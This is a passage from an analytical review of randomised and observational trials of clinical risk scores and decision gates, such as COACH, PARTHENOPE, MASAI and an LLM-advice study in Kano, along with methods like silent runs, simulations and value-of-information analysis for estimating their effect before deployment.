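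The UKGRIS result on recommended care is also inconclusive. The odds ratio was 1.16, with an interval of 0.70 to 1.92. From a starting rate of 75%, that interval allows anything from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 10. The trial was planned around a rise from 95% to 98%, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.6. The interval excludes that odds ratio but allows a rise of 3 percentage points from 75%, so whether UKGRIS ruled out the planned improvement depends on which measure is used.

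The Utrecht trial is more informative because its confidence interval rules out anything close to the planned ten-point fall in nausea, but still includes the two-point fall expected from the small amount of extra treatment. A hospital could reasonably conclude that displaying the risk alone has little benefit, without concluding that the drugs don't work.

In MARS-ED, the record of what doctors did is more informative than the count of deaths. The confidence interval for deaths is wide enough that the score could have prevented or caused nearly 3 deaths per 100 patients. But if doctors changed only one plan in 644, and the score affected patients only through their plans, it can't have changed the outcome of more than one patient in the trial. Chance could have made that count unusually low, but even the upper confidence limit for the share of changed plans is below 1%.

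The interval for AI Consult's odds ratio ranges from a reduction of nearly half in treatment failures to about one extra failure per 1,000 patients. The tool would have met a non-inferiority margin of two extra failures per 1,000, but the investigators did not set a margin in advance, so the trial can't formally establish non-inferiority.

The trial is much less reassuring about rare and serious harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled their odds. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would require more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend the trial.

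## Trials in which patients did better or needed less care

In four studies, patients had fewer deaths, heart attacks, clots or hospital stays when doctors used a risk score. Only one, an Italian trial of heart drugs, randomised individual patients and changed nothing except the treatment that the score determined. The other three combined the score with a new service, compared only four hospitals, or compared patients before and after a change. Three other trials tested gates that withhold care, where the aim is for patients to do no worse.

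### Admission and follow-up for heart failure

When emergency doctors rely on judgement alone to decide whether to admit patients with acute heart failure, they send some high-risk patients home and admit some low-risk ones. *Trial of an Intervention to Improve Acute Heart Failure Outcomes* (Lee, Straus and colleagues, 2023) tested a score for this decision in the COACH trial, which enrolled 5,452 patients at 10 hospitals in Ontario. The score, EHMRG30-ST, estimates the risk of death within 30 days from 11 items, including age, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and blood tests.

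In this stepped-wedge trial, all ten hospitals began with usual care and switched to the new approach at staggered, randomly assigned dates. After the switch, the protocol recommended admitting high-risk patients and discharging low-risk patients within three days, according to ReachMD. Doctors used their judgement for those in between. The hospitals also opened a clinic where discharged patients could quickly see a heart failure team.

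Within 30 days, 12.1% of patients in the new phase and 14.5% in the usual-care phase had died or been hospitalized for a cardiovascular cause. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares how fast these events occurred in the two phases, was 0.88 (interval 0.78 to 0.99). Over 20 months, the ratio was 0.95 (0.92 to 0.99). Most of the benefit came from fewer hospital stays, and The Hospitalist (2022) reports no significant difference in deaths.

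The trial did not greatly change how many patients stayed in hospital. The next table combines the share of patients in each risk tier, from The Hospitalist, with the early discharge rates from Healio's *Point-of-care risk tool in ED, rapid outpatient follow-up improves acute HF outcomes* (2022). The bottom row is calculated from the others.

| Risk tier | Share of patients, usual care | Share of patients, new approach | Early discharge, usual care | Early discharge, new approach |
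|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18% | 24% | 58.2% | 57.0% |
| Intermediate | 28% | 32% | 44.2% | 50.7% |
| High | 54% | 44% | 27.0% | 19.1% |
| All patients | 100% | 100% | about 37% | about 38% |

Early discharge includes hospital stays of up to three days, so these figures show who stayed longer than that rather than who was admitted. The overall rate barely changed, although it would have fallen from 37% to 35% if the mix of patients had stayed the same. Doctors discharged fewer high-risk patients and more intermediate-risk patients early. They did not discharge more low-risk patients early, although this was one of the score's two aims.

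These shifts are small compared with the benefit. Doctors kept about 85 high-risk patients in hospital whom they would otherwise have discharged early. A hazard ratio of 0.88 corresponds to about 40 fewer events among the 2,480 patients in the new phase. For the extra admissions to account for all 40, nearly half of them would have had to prevent an event. But even if every event under usual care had occurred in the high-risk tier, only 27% of those patients would have had one. Either the true effect was near the weak end of the interval, which allows as few as three events averted, or something besides the admissions helped. The calculation uses net changes, so it misses any cases in which doctors kept one high-risk patient in hospital instead of another.

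The clinic is the most obvious possible explanation for the better outcomes. Among low-risk patients who went home early, the median wait to see a cardiologist or internist fell from 12 days to 6. The clinic could then look after them for up to 30 days, the same period in which the investigators counted events. Other studies suggest that such care helps even without a score. In *STRONG-HF*, a randomised trial covered by The Hospitalist (2022), raising drug doses quickly around and after discharge cut the six-month risk of death or readmission for heart failure by 34%. *Implementation of early follow up care after heart failure hospitalization* (2021) linked early cardiology appointments to fewer emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths, but wasn't randomised.

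The COACH results don't separate the benefit of the score from that of the clinic, because each hospital introduced both at once. 2 Minute Medicine lists this as one of the trial's limitations. Separating them would have required some hospitals with only the score and others with only the clinic. The two may also depend on each other, since doctors may be willing to discharge intermediate-risk patients only if a clinic will see them within days.

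It isn't certain how much doctors used the score. Hospitals recorded an assessment for 2,442 of the 2,480 patients, but that doesn't prove that the doctor looked at the score before deciding. Fahim, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of the Comparison of Outcomes and Access to Care*, interviewed 21 staff members, who said that colleagues often used a different calculator, or forgot to use one and relied on clinical judgement. Each hospital also had a nurse navigator and coaching calls every two weeks, which another hospital would have to match.

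The result also calls for caution because high-risk patients made up 54% of the usual-care phase and 44% of the new phase, and healthier patients have fewer events whatever the hospital does. HCPLive reports that the statistical models adjusted for the time step, the hospital's teaching status and its yearly number of heart failure patients, but does not mention adjustment for the patients' own risk. If 7% of low-risk, 11% of intermediate-risk and 19% of high-risk patients had an event, the change in mix alone would lower the overall rate by about one percentage point, out of the 2.4 points observed.

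A patient who spends ten days in hospital has only 20 days left to be readmitted within the 30-day window, so longer stays can slightly lower the count without making anyone healthier. The first admission can't have counted as an event, or the rate would have been far above 14.5%. Longer stays affect the 20-month result less, but that result is also much smaller.

COACH is still the best evidence that a gate for emergency patients can be part of a programme that improves outcomes. It supports using the calculator and the clinic together, so a hospital that installed the calculator without the clinic would have little reason to expect the same result.

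### Setting the length of drug treatment

After doctors widen a narrowed heart artery and put in a stent, patients take aspirin and a second drug that stops blood platelets from clumping. Longer treatment prevents more heart attacks but also causes more bleeding. Treatment usually lasts 12 months after many of these procedures.

The PARTHENOPE trial, reported in *Optimal Duration of Dual Antiplatelet Therapy After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, compared that fixed period with one set by the DAPT score (named after dual antiplatelet therapy, the two-drug treatment). Investigators at 14 Italian centres randomly assigned 2,107 patients to one or the other. Patients in the score group took both drugs for 3, 6 or 24 months, depending on their score and on whether they had come in with an acute or a chronic condition.

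Over 24 months, 18.6% of patients in the score group and 22.2% in the standard group died or had a heart attack, a stroke, an urgent repeat procedure or significant bleeding. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.040). The largest reduction was in heart attacks, which were 2.3 percentage points less common in the score group. Deaths and major bleeding did not increase.

PARTHENOPE avoids several of the problems that weakened the trials in the previous section. Nobody in the score group was assigned 12 months of treatment, so by design the score changed the planned treatment of every patient in that group. GRACE changed very few decisions in English hospitals.

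The DAPT score also comes closer than most scores to estimating benefit. According to *The evolution of dual antiplatelet therapy in patients with coronary artery disease*, its developers combined the risks of clotting and bleeding to find patients who would gain or lose from treatment beyond a year. It does this only moderately well. *Application of Modern Clinical Risk Scores in the Global Assessment of Risks* gives C-statistics of 0.70 for the clotting model and 0.68 for the bleeding model. The score ranks patients worse than the new Epic sepsis model does at any of its four sites, but its use was followed by better outcomes because it was connected to a treatment that works and often changed that treatment.

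The comparison doesn't show whether the score chose the right patients for longer and shorter treatment. Some patients in the score group took the drugs for twice as long as usual, and that alone could have prevented heart attacks. To test the score's choices, the investigators would also have needed a group in which everybody took the drugs for 24 months, or in which a similar share of patients, chosen at random, did so. Longer treatment normally causes more bleeding, so the lack of extra bleeding suggests that the sorting did some good. But the shorter courses could have offset the added bleeding even if the score had assigned them badly.

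The standard group also followed a fixed rule for the length of treatment, whereas many cardiologists already adjust it to the patient. A hospital where they do this well has less to gain than the trial suggests. *Polymer-free amphilimus-eluting stents vs. biodegradable-polymer everolimus stents for PCI* reports that only the people who assessed events were blinded. Treating doctors knew the assignment, which could have influenced softer outcomes such as the decision to repeat a procedure.

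### A clot-risk calculator in four hospitals

Patients bedridden with a serious illness can develop blood clots, and a small dose of a blood thinner prevents some of these clots. The IMPROVE-DD score estimates the risk of clots from eight items worth one to three points each, including an earlier clot, cancer, a week of immobility and a raised D-dimer (a blood marker of clotting). A total of 2 or 3 means intermediate risk, and 4 or more means high risk.

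MDedge's *EHR-based thromboembolism risk tool boosted prophylaxis* (2022) reports a trial at four Northwell Health hospitals in New York. Two hospitals had the clot-risk score built into their electronic records, and the other two provided usual care. The 10,699 patients were over 60 and had conditions such as heart failure, stroke or a serious infection.

| Measure | Usual care | With the calculator |
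|---|---|---|
| Appropriate clot prevention in hospital | 72.5% | 80.1% |
| Appropriate clot prevention at discharge | 7.5% | 13.6% |
| Clots in veins or arteries, to 30 days after discharge | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Major bleeding | 0.22% | 0.15% |
| Death from any cause | 7.0% | 9.1% |

The investigators reported relative increases in prescribing of 52% and 93%, but those figures match odds ratios. About 10% more patients got appropriate prevention in hospital, and about 80% more got it at discharge, where the starting rate was very low.

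Alex Spyropoulos, who led the trial, said it was the first time such a tool had changed both prescribing and hard outcomes. Outside experts were less convinced, mainly because mortality was 2.1 percentage points higher with the calculator, almost twice the fall in clots. Spyropoulos attributed the higher mortality to an uneven spread of COVID-19 during the trial, which ran from December 2020 to January 2022. Gregory Piazza, a specialist in clot prevention in Boston, asked for more analysis of the deaths and more detail on the arterial clots. Elaine Hylek, whom the conference had invited to discuss the results, suggested that selection bias and differences in treatment might have distorted the comparison.

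COVID is a plausible explanation, and since it also causes clots, an excess of cases would have made the calculator's results on clots look worse. But if the explanation is right, the two groups were not alike, which weakens every comparison between them. Randomising only four hospitals can't be relied on to balance the groups. There are six ways to pick two hospitals out of four, so if the calculator did nothing and the hospitals simply differed, the two with the fewest clots would end up in the calculator group one time in six by chance.

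The effect identity gives another reason to doubt that the calculator caused the whole 1.1-point drop in the overall clot rate. At most about 14% of patients got prevention because of the calculator, if nobody gained it both in hospital and at discharge. The drugs would have had to reduce these patients' risk by eight points on average, twice the overall clot rate under usual care. Doctors may have added the drugs for unusually high-risk patients, and may have switched others to a better drug or dose, which wouldn't change the number who got prevention. Even so, the calculator probably didn't cause the whole drop. Arterial clots, which fell from 0.7% to 0.25%, account for over a third of it, and doctors give these drugs to medical inpatients mainly to prevent clots in veins.

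Hylek also pointed out that the trial had no data on whether patients took the drugs they were prescribed, and that fewer than one in seven patients left hospital with appropriate clot prevention even when doctors had the calculator. The increase in prescribing is credible and worth having, but confirming the fall in clots requires a trial with many more hospitals.

### Deterioration alerts in New Jersey

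The Epic Deterioration Index, from the same company as the sepsis model, estimates the risk that a hospital patient will suddenly get worse. It recalculates the risk every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age. At 11 hospitals in New Jersey, a patient who reaches the highest risk category now triggers an automatic message to a rapid response team, a group of critical care staff who come to the bedside.

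RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, announced the results in July, when *NEJM AI* published the study. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the alerts to 18.6% afterwards. The share of high-risk stays with a team visit rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

This would be a very large effect for an alert, but the study compared patients before and after the change, so anything else that changed in the meantime may have contributed. The odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for the patients' risk and 24% lower by the unadjusted figures, so differences between the patients account for some of the fall. Differences that the records don't capture may account for more.

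The extra team visits alone can't easily explain the fall in deaths. An extra 12% of patients got a visit, and the death rate fell by 4.5 percentage points, or by a little over three after adjustment. If the gate worked only through the extra visits, each would have had to cut the patient's risk of death by at least 27 points on average, in a group whose average risk was 23%. Earlier visits to patients who would have had one anyway could also have helped, as could the staff training that came with the alerts. The researchers credit the combination of training, greater awareness, alerts and team messages. Xi (2026) calls the result an association in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*.

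A change in record keeping could also lower the death rate in the high-risk group without saving anyone. If nurses who know about the alerts measure vital signs more often, the score will detect brief dips in less ill patients. Adding these patients to the high-risk group lowers its average mortality.

Patients whose scores peaked just below the threshold can help show whether the gate lowered mortality among flagged patients. They were in the same hospitals in the same years and had almost the same risk, but their scores triggered no automatic message. Suppose that 10% of them died before the alerts were introduced. If 8% died afterwards, their mortality fell by a fifth, about as much as among flagged patients, and something other than the gate probably caused both falls. If 9.8% died afterwards, general improvements in care can explain little of the fall among flagged patients, and the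 gate becomes a much better explanation.

Researchers can also look only at the period after the change and compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it. Risk rises smoothly with the score, so without alerts, mortality should rise smoothly too. If the alerts save lives, mortality should drop at the threshold where they begin, or at least rise less than expected.

Neither comparison is perfect. Training may help patients below the threshold too, and the comparison would then isolate the effect of the message and understate the effect of the whole programme. Busy response teams might neglect patients without a flag, which would make the gate look better than it is. A patient treated early may never reach a higher score, so the gate can also affect who counts as just below the threshold. Still, this check needs only data that the hospitals already hold. The announcement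 gives no figures for patients just below the threshold, and without them the fall in deaths is promising but weak evidence for the alert.

### Gates meant to withhold care

A gate that withholds care succeeds if patients use less care and their outcomes are non-inferior. Investigators have to measure both, because outcomes will also be unchanged if doctors ignore the gate, as they did in MARS-ED.

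The HEART Pathway for chest pain clearly reduced care. Saito and colleagues summarise a trial at one US hospital with 282 patients.

| Measure | Usual care | HEART Pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Early discharge | 18.4% | 39.7% |
| Cardiac testing, such as a stress test or angiography | 68.8% | 56.7% |
| Median stay | 21.9 hours | 9.9 hours |

The trial was designed to show a reduction in testing, and it narrowly did (p = 0.048). It had no non-inferiority margin for safety. None of the about 56 patients sent home early had a major cardiac event, but with so few patients, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Many emergency doctors would accept no more than 1%, and ruling out a higher rate would have required roughly 370 early discharges without an event.

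The case for safety therefore depends more on accuracy studies. Saito and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 25,266 patients in which 99% of those with a low HEART score had no major cardiac event in the short term. The pathway's troponin tests should catch some of the other 1%. A later study at three US sites found that the benefits lasted for a year.

There are much larger trials in breast screening. In the United States, WISDOM randomly assigned about 28,000 women aged 40 to 74 to either a yearly mammogram or a schedule based on their risk, which the investigators estimated from genetic tests, family history and other factors. The risk-based schedule gave some women more screening than a yearly mammogram, but many more women got less. Women at the highest risk alternated between a mammogram and an MRI scan every six months. Most women had a mammogram every two years, and those in their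 forties at low risk could wait until they were 50 or their risk rose.

*JAMA* published the results in December 2025. The main measure of harm was the rate of cancers found at stage IIB or later, when they are larger or have spread to lymph nodes. The rate was 30 per 100,000 women a year with risk-based screening and 48 with annual screening. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 40 fewer to 4 more. Because the upper end was below the increase that the investigators had agreed in advance to tolerate, risk-based screening was judged no worse than annual screening on this measure.

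WISDOM did not significantly reduce biopsies, which was its other main goal, although women had fewer mammograms. Late cancers were so rare that the result depends on a few dozen cases, and the trial was too short to measure deaths from breast cancer. The trial supports less frequent mammograms for women at lower risk as part of the whole scheme, which also gave extra scans to the women most likely to need them.

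In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which included about 106,000 women, an AI system first scored the examinations of half the women from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. This cut the number of readings by 44%.

A single reader may miss a tumour that a second would have spotted. Such a tumour is often found before the next screening round, as an interval cancer. The investigators set a margin of 20%, so the gate would have failed if the confidence interval had included an increase of that size or more. *The Lancet* published the result in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI system and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The gate passed narrowly, and the trial doesn't show that the gate reduces interval cancers.

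Radiologists using the AI system also found more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, with a similar rate of false alarms. The higher count is not necessarily a benefit, because some of the additional cancers may be slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologist, in addition to deciding how many people read each image, so the trial, like COACH, tested a package. The marks may have helped a single reader find cancers that a second reader would have caught. A clinic that used the software only to decide how many people read each image could not assume that doing so was safe.

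### Does a set action explain the difference?

Many researchers argue that the scores that help are those tied to a set action at a point where someone has to make a decision. Saito and colleagues use this to explain the success of COACH, which addressed a real choice in the emergency department, put the score into the normal workflow and connected each result to a plan of care. They draw the same lesson from PARTHENOPE and the HEART Pathway.

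The idea was formed from five cardiovascular trials after their results were known. Because the trials are few and differ in disease, country, treatment and design, several explanations will fit the results. Adding the other trials with clinical outcomes tests the idea somewhat more rigorously.

| Trial | Action tied to the score | Did care change? | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COACH | Admission, or discharge to a new clinic | Somewhat | Better |
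| PARTHENOPE | 3, 6 or 24 months of drugs | For every patient, by design | Better |
| HEART Pathway | Early discharge or further tests | Yes | No events among patients sent home early |
| IMPROVE-DD | Clot prevention, left to the doctor | Somewhat | Fewer clots, more deaths |
| AGRIS | Early angiography and drugs | Somewhat | No better |
| UKGRIS | Early angiography and drugs | Hardly | No clear improvement |
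| AI Consult | Suggested diagnosis and treatment | Little | No clear improvement |
| REVEAL-HF | None | Hardly | No clear improvement |
| MARS-ED | None | One plan in 644 | No clear improvement |

The bottom two rows fit well, and so does the first Utrecht trial, because none of these scores came with a recommended action.

AGRIS and UKGRIS don't fit well with the explanation that trials succeed when the score is linked to an action. Both tied the GRACE score to recommended treatments, and whether to send a patient for angiography within a day is as real a decision as whether to admit one. All five trials that Saito and colleagues review had a linked action, so that can't explain why three succeeded and two did not. Saito and colleagues argue that the GRACE trials show how hard it is to turn a risk estimate into action, and that in AGRIS providing a score was not enough to change what clinicians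 did. But they also report that AGRIS supplied treatment recommendations and that early invasive treatment increased modestly. If a trial counts as properly linked only when it succeeds, no result could contradict the explanation.

AI Consult is another awkward case because clinical officers seldom followed its advice fully, even though the advice was specific, mostly sound and given during the visit. IMPROVE-DD is awkward in the opposite direction, because doctors could ignore the calculator and patients still had fewer clots. But four hospitals are too few to support a strong conclusion.

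The effect identity explains these cases better. A linked action helps change decisions, but patients benefit only if the changed decisions involve a treatment that works for them. In PARTHENOPE the treatment changed for everybody, and the drugs are known to prevent heart attacks. In AGRIS some treatment changed, but the case for rushing high-scoring patients to angiography rests mainly on subgroup analyses of two earlier trials, TIMACS and VERDICT, and chance can easily make such analyses misleading. This explanation also comes after the fact, but others can test its prediction that a gate with a firm rule and a weak treatment will fail.

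On the present evidence, pairing a score with a set action seems necessary for a benefit, but not sufficient. A proper test would give every clinician the same score and recommend an action to a random half of them. The second Utrecht study, by Kappen and colleagues, came closest to this design, but it was not randomised.

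## Estimating the effect before the gate goes live

In the MARS-ED trial, doctors who saw the risk score changed one of 644 treatment plans. A pilot study of 100 patients would probably have found no changes. From that result, the investigators could have inferred, before enrolling 1,303 patients, that the score would change fewer than about one plan in 25 and so could hardly affect deaths. Four methods can give this kind of early warning, though each tests only some of the steps from score to outcome.

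| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The finished score and live patient data | Number and timing of flags, and how many patients staff had already treated | Whether staff would heed the flags, and everything after that |
| Decision model or simulation | An estimate for each link, plus staff capacity | Expected events averted, with a range | Any link whose value is an assumption, often the effect of the action |
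| Paired decision study | Clinicians' plans before and after they see the advice | How many plans change, and whether they get better | Whether staff carry out the new plans and patients benefit |
| Reuse of trial data | Outcomes from a trial of an earlier version, and the new version's flags for the same patients | A range for the outcome under the new version | How staff and patients respond to flags that the trial never raised |

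### Silent runs

A silent run first shows whether the score works in a live record system, where a blood result that was complete in the research data may reach the ward's computer six hours late. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends measuring missing data, drift (gradual change in the data), computing delays and the number of alerts at this stage.

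To predict the gate's effect, investigators also need to know how many flagged patients staff have already treated. In the 1,000-patient example, a silent run would show that only 120 of the 300 flagged patients were still untreated, so the gate could avert at most six events even if staff followed every flag.

If the score flags a patient at 2 pm and a doctor who has not seen the flag orders antibiotics at 4 pm, the gate could not have added the treatment but might have brought it forward by two hours. Investigators should therefore record when each flag occurred and when staff acted, and separate patients treated before the flag, after it, or not at all.

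In the 2021 Michigan study of Epic's first sepsis model, nearly four in five correct flags were for patients whom doctors treated in time. When staff can see the scores, some of that timely treatment may be due to them. A silent run removes this doubt by hiding the scores from staff.

Evaluators can also use the number of flags to roughly estimate the workload for staff. If each alert took five minutes, the 24 to 69 alerts per case of sepsis from Epic's updated model would take between two and almost six hours.

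Investigators should store the raw scores as well as the flags, so they can recount the flags at other thresholds. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how many people switch between flagged and unflagged as the threshold moves. Among the thresholds they tried, up to 49% of people switched in hospital records of patients with diabetes, and up to 64% in a national health survey. A small change to the threshold just before launch can therefore make the results of a silent run out of date.

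Hospitals also use silent runs to make practical decisions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British system whose findings were at first hidden from radiologists and clinicians. The team later reviewed the findings and used them to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety case.

There is no standard way to do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy and monitor clinical AI, found that methods vary. It cites Tikhomirov and colleagues' 2026 review of silent trials, which found large differences in terminology and reporting and no formal guidance. So two hospitals may each report a successful silent run even though only one checked whether staff had already acted.

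Any weakness in how investigators define the event also affects a silent run. *The silent trial* describes a test of a model for obstructive hydronephrosis, swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery, but the decision to operate depends partly on the patient's wishes and the surgeon's opinion. A model could therefore look accurate because it predicts surgeons' habits.

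### Decision models and simulations

A decision model multiplies the links, which gave an estimate of three events averted in the 1,000-patient example. Suppose a silent run has confirmed the 120 untreated patients and their 20% risk, but staff might follow 30% to 70% of flags and treatment might prevent 10% to 35% of events. The gate could then avert between 0.7 and 5.9 events.

Investigators can decide which link to study first by varying one at a time. The estimate ranges from 1.8 to 4.2 events averted if only the share of flags that staff follow is uncertain, and from 1.2 to 4.2 if only the treatment effect is. Better evidence on the treatment would therefore be slightly more informative than a survey of how staff respond.

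Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when staff have limited time. Suppose the 120 patients arrive at random over a 30-day month, four a day on average, and a response team can see four a day. If patients who aren't seen the day they arrive are never seen, the team will see only about 97 of the 120, because it can't save unused visits from a quiet day for a busy one. If the team could see six a day, it would see about 114.

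A simulation handles this by drawing random arrivals and following each patient through the system. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the plan for a review of such work, calls simulations with this randomness stochastic. In a deterministic simulation, exactly four patients would arrive every day, so the problem would not appear.

*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* applies the method to surgical patients' readmission through an emergency department within 30 days. The simulation follows patients from surgery to discharge, calculates their risks and gives each day's limited places to those at highest risk. It compares scores that differ in AUC and timing, with some ready when surgery ends and others only on the day of discharge. An early score can be more useful than a more accurate late one because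 a patient who misses a place one day can still get one the next.

Hospitals can also use APLUS ML, a ready-made Python library that Michael Wornow and three colleagues described in 2023. The user specifies the steps of care, the staffing limits, and the costs and benefits of each possible patient outcome. The library then estimates whether the model's benefits outweigh its costs in that workflow, and by how much.

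APLUS ML's *Tutorial (PAD)* compares three models from Stanford for detecting peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries, usually in the legs. About half of the people who have it notice no symptoms. The models had AUCs of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.81. If a specialist clinic has only a few places a week, it might be able to fill them with patients who have the disease using either of the two better models, and the higher AUC would then bring no benefit. With more places, the clinic would need the model to identify less obvious cases, and the difference could matter.

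Researchers developing a score for undiagnosed hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, plan to use the same tool. According to their protocol, *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, they will model specialist supply, clinic capacity and follow-up rates before they commit money to deploying the score.

Even a detailed simulation can't show that one of its inputs is wrong. A simulation built on the UKGRIS planners' overestimate of usual care would have produced a precise estimate that didn't apply to the real hospitals.

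### Deciding whether a trial is worth its cost

Once investigators have a range for the effect, they can use value-of-information analysis to calculate what a trial would be worth. The analysis compares the decision a hospital would make now with the decisions it would make after learning more, so evidence has value in this sense only if it could change what the hospital does.

Suppose a hospital group thinks a gate is equally likely to avert one or five events per 1,000 patients. The group values each averted event at $10,000, and running the gate costs $25 per patient.

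| Per 1,000 patients | Gate averts 5 events | Gate averts 1 event | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of averted events | $50,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of the gate | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Net value | $25,000 | −$15,000 | $5,000 |

Without more evidence, the group should install the gate, because it can expect to gain $500,000 over the next 100,000 patients. If the group knew which case was true, it would install the gate only in the good case, and its expected gain would be half of $2.5 million, or $1.25 million. The $750,000 difference is the most that any study could be worth to the group, so it should reject a trial that costs more.

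A real trial is worth much less, because its result can be wrong and it takes time. Suppose the group enrols 40,000 of the 100,000 patients and individually randomises half of them to the gate. If 10% of patients have the event without the gate, the trial would identify the true case about three times in four. Acting on its result would raise the average net value from $5,000 to $7,500 per 1,000 patients, a gain of $150,000 over the remaining 60,000.

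Meanwhile, the 20,000 patients in the comparison group would go without a gate worth an average of $5 per patient, a total loss of $100,000. That leaves $50,000 to pay for the trial. Few hospitals could run a trial of 40,000 patients for that, so the hospital group should install the gate without one. But if other hospitals in the same position would use the result for another million patients, that would add $2.5 million to its value. A national funder may then have good reason to pay for the trial.

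The calculated value of a trial depends on the initial odds that the gate works, which are a judgement. A vendor who is certain that its gate works would calculate that a trial has no value. The group should therefore base those odds on evidence such as a silent run and earlier trials of the treatment.

### A paired decision study in Nigeria

A silent run can't show whether advice improves decisions. In a paired decision study, clinicians write a plan, see the advice and then write the plan again. Because each patient has both plans, differences between patients can't distort the comparison, and a few hundred patients can be enough for a fairly precise result.

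*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this design at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The 21 participating health workers had a three-year diploma in community health. A worker examined a patient and wrote a plan, then received comments on it from a language model and could revise it. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. After seeing the test results, the physician rated the worker's initial and final plans without being told which was which.

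The study covered 660 visits. In the early weeks, a software error always showed physicians the original plan first, so the team based the ratings on the 491 visits after the fix. Patients with relevant symptoms could also have laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, which gave a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

After receiving the advice, workers revised prescriptions in 54% of visits, diagnoses in 41% and tests in 33%. They said the advice had helped them give better care in 95% of visits, but the treating physicians saw much less improvement. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

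| Measure | Original plan | Change after the advice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | 64% | −0.9 points | −4.0 to +2.2 |
| Plans that omit a needed drug | 38% | −2.5 points | −4.9 to −0.1 |
| Plans that omit needed care instructions | 41% | −2.2 points | −4.4 to 0.0 |
| Tests of little use, per 100 patients | 8.0 | +2.2 | +0.2 to +4.2 |
| Wrong treatment for the three tested conditions | 7.4% | −0.4 points | −1.2 to +0.4 |

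The advice had mixed effects on laboratory testing. For every 100 eligible patients, workers ordered about four fewer malaria tests after the advice, about four more urine tests and about five more anaemia tests. Nearly all of the added tests were negative or unwarranted by symptoms, and the advice did not significantly reduce the number of missed cases. In one case, the model's advice was to make sure that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test and kept the drug, and the patient turned out to have malaria.

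The workers did little to filter the advice. The model made about 3.8 suggestions per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model to classify them and found that 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Based on their counts, workers followed 37% of the first group and 34% of the second. A gate that relies on a clinician to reject bad advice would get little protection from filtering this weak.

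The measured effect of the advice also depended on who judged the plans. The team chose 59 patients for whom the treating physician saw a large potential harm or a large change between the plans, and academic physicians reviewed their written records. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans, and this rate fell by 16 percentage points after the advice. For the same patients, the treating physicians reported a fall of only about four points, which could easily be chance. Much of the disagreement concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have had good reason to doubt that the extra treatment would work for their own patients.

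In the Kenyan AI Consult trial, reviewers of written records also favoured the assisted plans, but patients did not clearly do better. A researcher who had only the academics' ratings from Kano would also have reported a success there.

The Kano study can't show whether the advice would have improved patients' health, because no patient received either of the worker's plans. The physicians estimated how much healthy life patients would have lost under each plan, but these estimates were very imprecise. The average estimated loss under the original plans was 1,018 hours, and the interval for the change after the advice ran from about 840 hours less to 545 hours more.

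The setting may also have affected the workers' decisions. They knew nobody would act on their plans, they faced no pressure from patients to prescribe, and they had to submit each plan for comment. On a busy ward, a clinician could close the message unread. Someone who knows advice is coming may also write a careless first plan, which would make the advice look more useful than it is.

### Using an old trial to judge a new version

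Developers update risk scores more often than anyone can run trials. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) examines how much a trial of one version can reveal about the next. Researchers run the new version on the trial patients' records and compare its flags with those that staff received. The trial already shows what happened where the versions agree, but it provides no direct evidence about the effect of flagging a patient whom no earlier version flagged.

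Their method requires four assumptions, beyond random assignment of hospitals or staff to the versions:

- The score affects patients only through its output for each patient and through its general performance, which influences how far staff trust it.
- With the same output for the same patient, a better-performing version never leads to a worse outcome. Nurses who know that most alerts are false may respond slowly to a correct one.
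- When the score raises no flag, staff act as they would without any score.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum, such as death and survival.

Suppose a trial compared care with and without a sepsis score, and the developer now has an update to the score that performs equally well overall. Of every 1,000 patients, both versions flag 80, the old one alone flags 20, the new one alone flags another 20, and neither flags the remaining 880. In the trial, 916 of 1,000 patients survived without the score and 925 with it.

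For 980 of these patients, the trial shows that 908 would survive under the update. Of the 20 newly flagged patients, 16 survive without a flag, but nobody knows how many would survive with one. The overall survival estimate therefore depends on what further assumptions researchers make.

| Assumption about the 20 newly flagged patients | Survivors among them | Survivors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
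| Anything could happen | 0 to 20 | 908 to 928 |
| A correct prediction is never worse than a wrong one | 7 to 19 | 915 to 927 |
| No flag does harm | 16 to 20 | 924 to 928 |

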